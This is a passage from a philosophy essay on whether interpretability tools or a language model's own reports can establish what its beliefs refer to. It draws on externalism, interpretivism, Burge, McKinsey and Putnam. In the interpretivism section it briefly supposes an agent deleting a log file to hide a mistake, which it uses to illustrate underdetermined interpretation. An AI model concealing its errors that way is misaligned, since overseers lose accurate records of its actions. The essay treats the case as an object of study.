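The narrow entry is enough to predict what the agent will do. If the agent closed the account in the test without checking who sent the email, it will do the same at the bank when it receives the same text. This is why developers can learn from tests with invented customers. But only the wide entry shows whose account the agent is trying to close. If the agent believes that Dana Whitlock sent the email but somebody else did, it has a false belief about a real customer, whereas in the test it couldn't have been right or wrong about her.

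The same division applies to other uses of a thought log:

| What someone wants to find out | Is narrow content enough? |
|---|---|
| What the agent will write or do, given the same input | Yes |
| Whether a state is a goal or only a belief | Usually, because this depends on what the state does inside the agent |
| Whether changing a state would change the agent's behaviour | Yes |
| Which person or thing a plan would affect | No |
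| Whether a belief is true | Not if its truth depends on the environment |
| Whether the agent knows something about water | No |

Externalism has caused interpretability researchers little trouble because much of their work is about questions for which narrow content is enough.

### Interpretivism

Interpretivism, which Lederman and Mahowald call interpretationism, seems to make verification much easier. If having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it, there is no hidden relation to look for, and a good interpretation is sufficient evidence of the belief.

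*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a paper for a 2026 conference, raises an objection that goes back to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may explain an agent's behaviour equally well. Suppose an agent deletes a log file. It may want to free disk space and believe that nobody needs the file, or it may want to hide a mistake and believe that the file would reveal it. If both interpretations fit everything the agent does, and an agent's beliefs are simply those it has under the best interpretation, as interpretivism holds, there is no fact about which interpretation is right. A thought log would then depend on choices that the interpreter made beforehand. The paper concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or defend constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

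In the example of the deleted file, more evidence may help show why the agent deleted it. An agent that wanted disk space would presumably delete other large files too, while one hiding a mistake might leave them and delete a small file that mentioned the mistake. Requiring the agent's beliefs and goals to fit together rationally would rule out more interpretations.

We can interpret the Earth model, like its twin, as believing that H₂O puts out fires or that XYZ does. Both interpretations fit its answers and make it equally rational. Donald Davidson, one of the founders of interpretivism, thought that interpreters should also consider the objects in a speaker's environment. That constraint would select H₂O for the Earth model, but only because it reintroduces the causal relation. An interpretivist must therefore either accept that nothing settles which liquid the model's beliefs are about,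 or look at where its text came from, like everyone else.

DeVita raises a different objection, that interpretivism attributes too much. We can explain a robot vacuum's movements by saying that it wants to find dust, but DeVita denies that this explanation describes anything real. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers a more cautious version of interpretivism, on which models have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These explain behaviour as beliefs and desires do, but may not be real ones. This weakens the attitude without changing its content, so a quasi-belief that water is wet still has to be about water.

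DeVita prefers to avoid psychological words and describe a model's answer as the result of a query acting on a store of information. DeVita calls a state that plays the role of knowledge a K-state. The description is easy to verify because it fits both twin models equally well. But a K-state resembles knowledge only if it leads to correct answers, and we can't tell whether an answer about "water" is correct without knowing which liquid it is about.

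### Asking the model

A chatbot will readily produce the sentence "By 'water' I mean water", which may well be true. McCullagh explains that Davidson held that people know what their own statements mean because they can give the conditions under which those statements are true by reusing the same words. Someone who says "Wagner died happy" can add that this statement is true if and only if Wagner died happy. Similarly, if the model's word "water" refers to anything, then its sentence "My word 'water' refers to water" must be true, because both occurrences of the word refer to the same thing. The twin model's identical sentence is true for the same reason, although it is about XYZ.

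The sentence is poor evidence because the model would produce it anyway. A report changes the odds that the model has the right relation to water as follows:

*odds after the report = odds before it × P(report | relation) / P(report | no relation)*

Suppose the model, when asked, says 98% of the time that it means water. If its training text had been ant trails that matched human writing letter for letter, it would have the same weights and would give that answer just as often. The same is true if the text came from people but reference requires an intention that the model lacks. In both cases the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.98, or 1, so the answer doesn't change the odds that the model means water.

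Burge argued in 1988 that externalism is compatible with people knowing their own thoughts. His main example is a judgement like "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." Making this judgement involves thinking that water is wet, so the judgement can't be false. Oscar can't tell H₂O from XYZ, but on either planet he is right about what he is thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* compares this with writing, since nobody can write "I am thinking that water is wet" without writing "water is wet".

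The comparison also shows why Burge's argument doesn't help with models. Writing the long sentence guarantees only that the short one is on the page. Burge's judgement guarantees a thought about water because the person making it already has the concept of water, and we were trying to find out whether a model has that concept.

Burge's judgements also cover very little. Boghossian points out that someone can judge that they believe or fear something without believing or fearing it. Even "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" can be false, because it is about a moment that has passed. Knowing that water boils at 100°C requires a lasting belief, so Burge's kind of self-knowledge wouldn't let a model establish that it has that belief.

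Boghossian's case of someone who moves to Twin Earth without noticing is harder for Burge if the person moves back and forth. If each stay is long enough for the traveller's word "water" to change its reference, the other liquid becomes a relevant alternative, like a counterfeit coin in a town full of counterfeits, and the traveller can't rule it out by introspection. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* adds that if someone tells the traveller about the moves but not their dates, the traveller can't say whether last year's "water" thoughts were about water or its Twin Earth counterpart. Boghossian concludes that the traveller never knew. Others reply that people can know what they are thinking without being able to tell it apart from every alternative. On either view, the traveller needs a record of the journeys to work out which liquid last year's thoughts were about.

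Boghossian also imagines a country where all coins have the same metal, size and design, and a coin's value depends only on which mint made it. Nobody could tell a coin's value by looking at it. The twin models are like two of these coins. Even if a model could examine its own activations perfectly, it could not tell from them which twin it was, and neither could a researcher with a probe, because the activations are the same in both twins.

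### Proving too much

If a model's report could establish the causal link, we could argue that the model is thinking that water is wet, that nothing can think this without being connected with water in the right way, and that the model is therefore connected with water in that way. This argument is suspiciously easy, because it would give us a fact about the world outside the model without anyone having to look at that world.

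McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, used an argument like this about people to show that externalism conflicts with self-knowledge. He considers three claims, where E is whatever fact about the outside world externalism says is needed for Oscar's thought:

1. Oscar knows, without investigating the world, that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. That he is thinking this necessarily depends on E.
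3. Nobody can know E without investigating the world.

McKinsey accepts that these claims are consistent if "depends" is meant in the sense in which Oscar's existence depends on his mother's. Oscar can know that he exists without investigating anything, but he can't deduce from this that his mother existed. But McKinsey thinks externalists can't mean this, because in that sense *all* of Oscar's mental states depend on something outside him. He thinks they must mean that Oscar could deduce E just from the concept of thinking that water is wet. If so, Oscar could combine this with his knowledge of his own thoughts and learn E without investigating anything, which contradicts the third claim.

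Some externalists reply that Oscar can't deduce any particular E from his concepts. Burge suggested that someone who lived alone on a planet without water might still arrive at the concept by forming a theory about H₂O molecules. Martin Davies and Crispin Wright reply that the deduction is valid but can't give anyone a new reason to believe its conclusion. An externalist who accepts that Oscar is thinking about water has already taken E for granted. Some philosophers, including McKinsey, instead give up the idea that people can know the contents of all their thoughts without investigating the world.

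Davies and Wright's reply applies especially well to language models. To treat a model's "I am thinking about water" as a report of a thought about water, and not just as a string of letters, we have to assume that the model stands in the right relation to water, so the report can't be our reason for believing that it does.

Putnam offered a more ambitious argument from the armchair. He imagined a world containing only brains, a vat, and computers that stimulate the brains so that they seem to live ordinary lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* stresses that this arrangement came about at random and that the brains have always been in the vat, so nobody who had seen the outside ever programmed the computers. Putnam thought he could show that he wasn't one of these brains:

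1. If I were one of these brains, my word "vat" wouldn't refer to vats, because I wouldn't have the right causal connection with any.
2. My word "vat" refers to vats.
3. So I am not one of these brains.

How did Putnam know the second premise? If the brain's word "vat" referred to something in the computer simulation, the brain could make the same argument, and its second premise would be true in its own language. *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* (1992) describes a common response, that if Putnam's argument worked, we couldn't know what our own words meant. It concludes that Putnam's way of arguing for a causal theory of reference has this consequence, but that not every such theory does.

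A text-only model, like Putnam's brains, has never seen a vat. But it differs from the brains because it learned from text written by people who had seen vats, so its word "vat" may refer to vats. The model trained on ant trails is closer to the brains, because nobody who had seen a vat influenced its text. Either model can repeat Putnam's argument word for word if we ask it to prove that it isn't like a brain in a vat.
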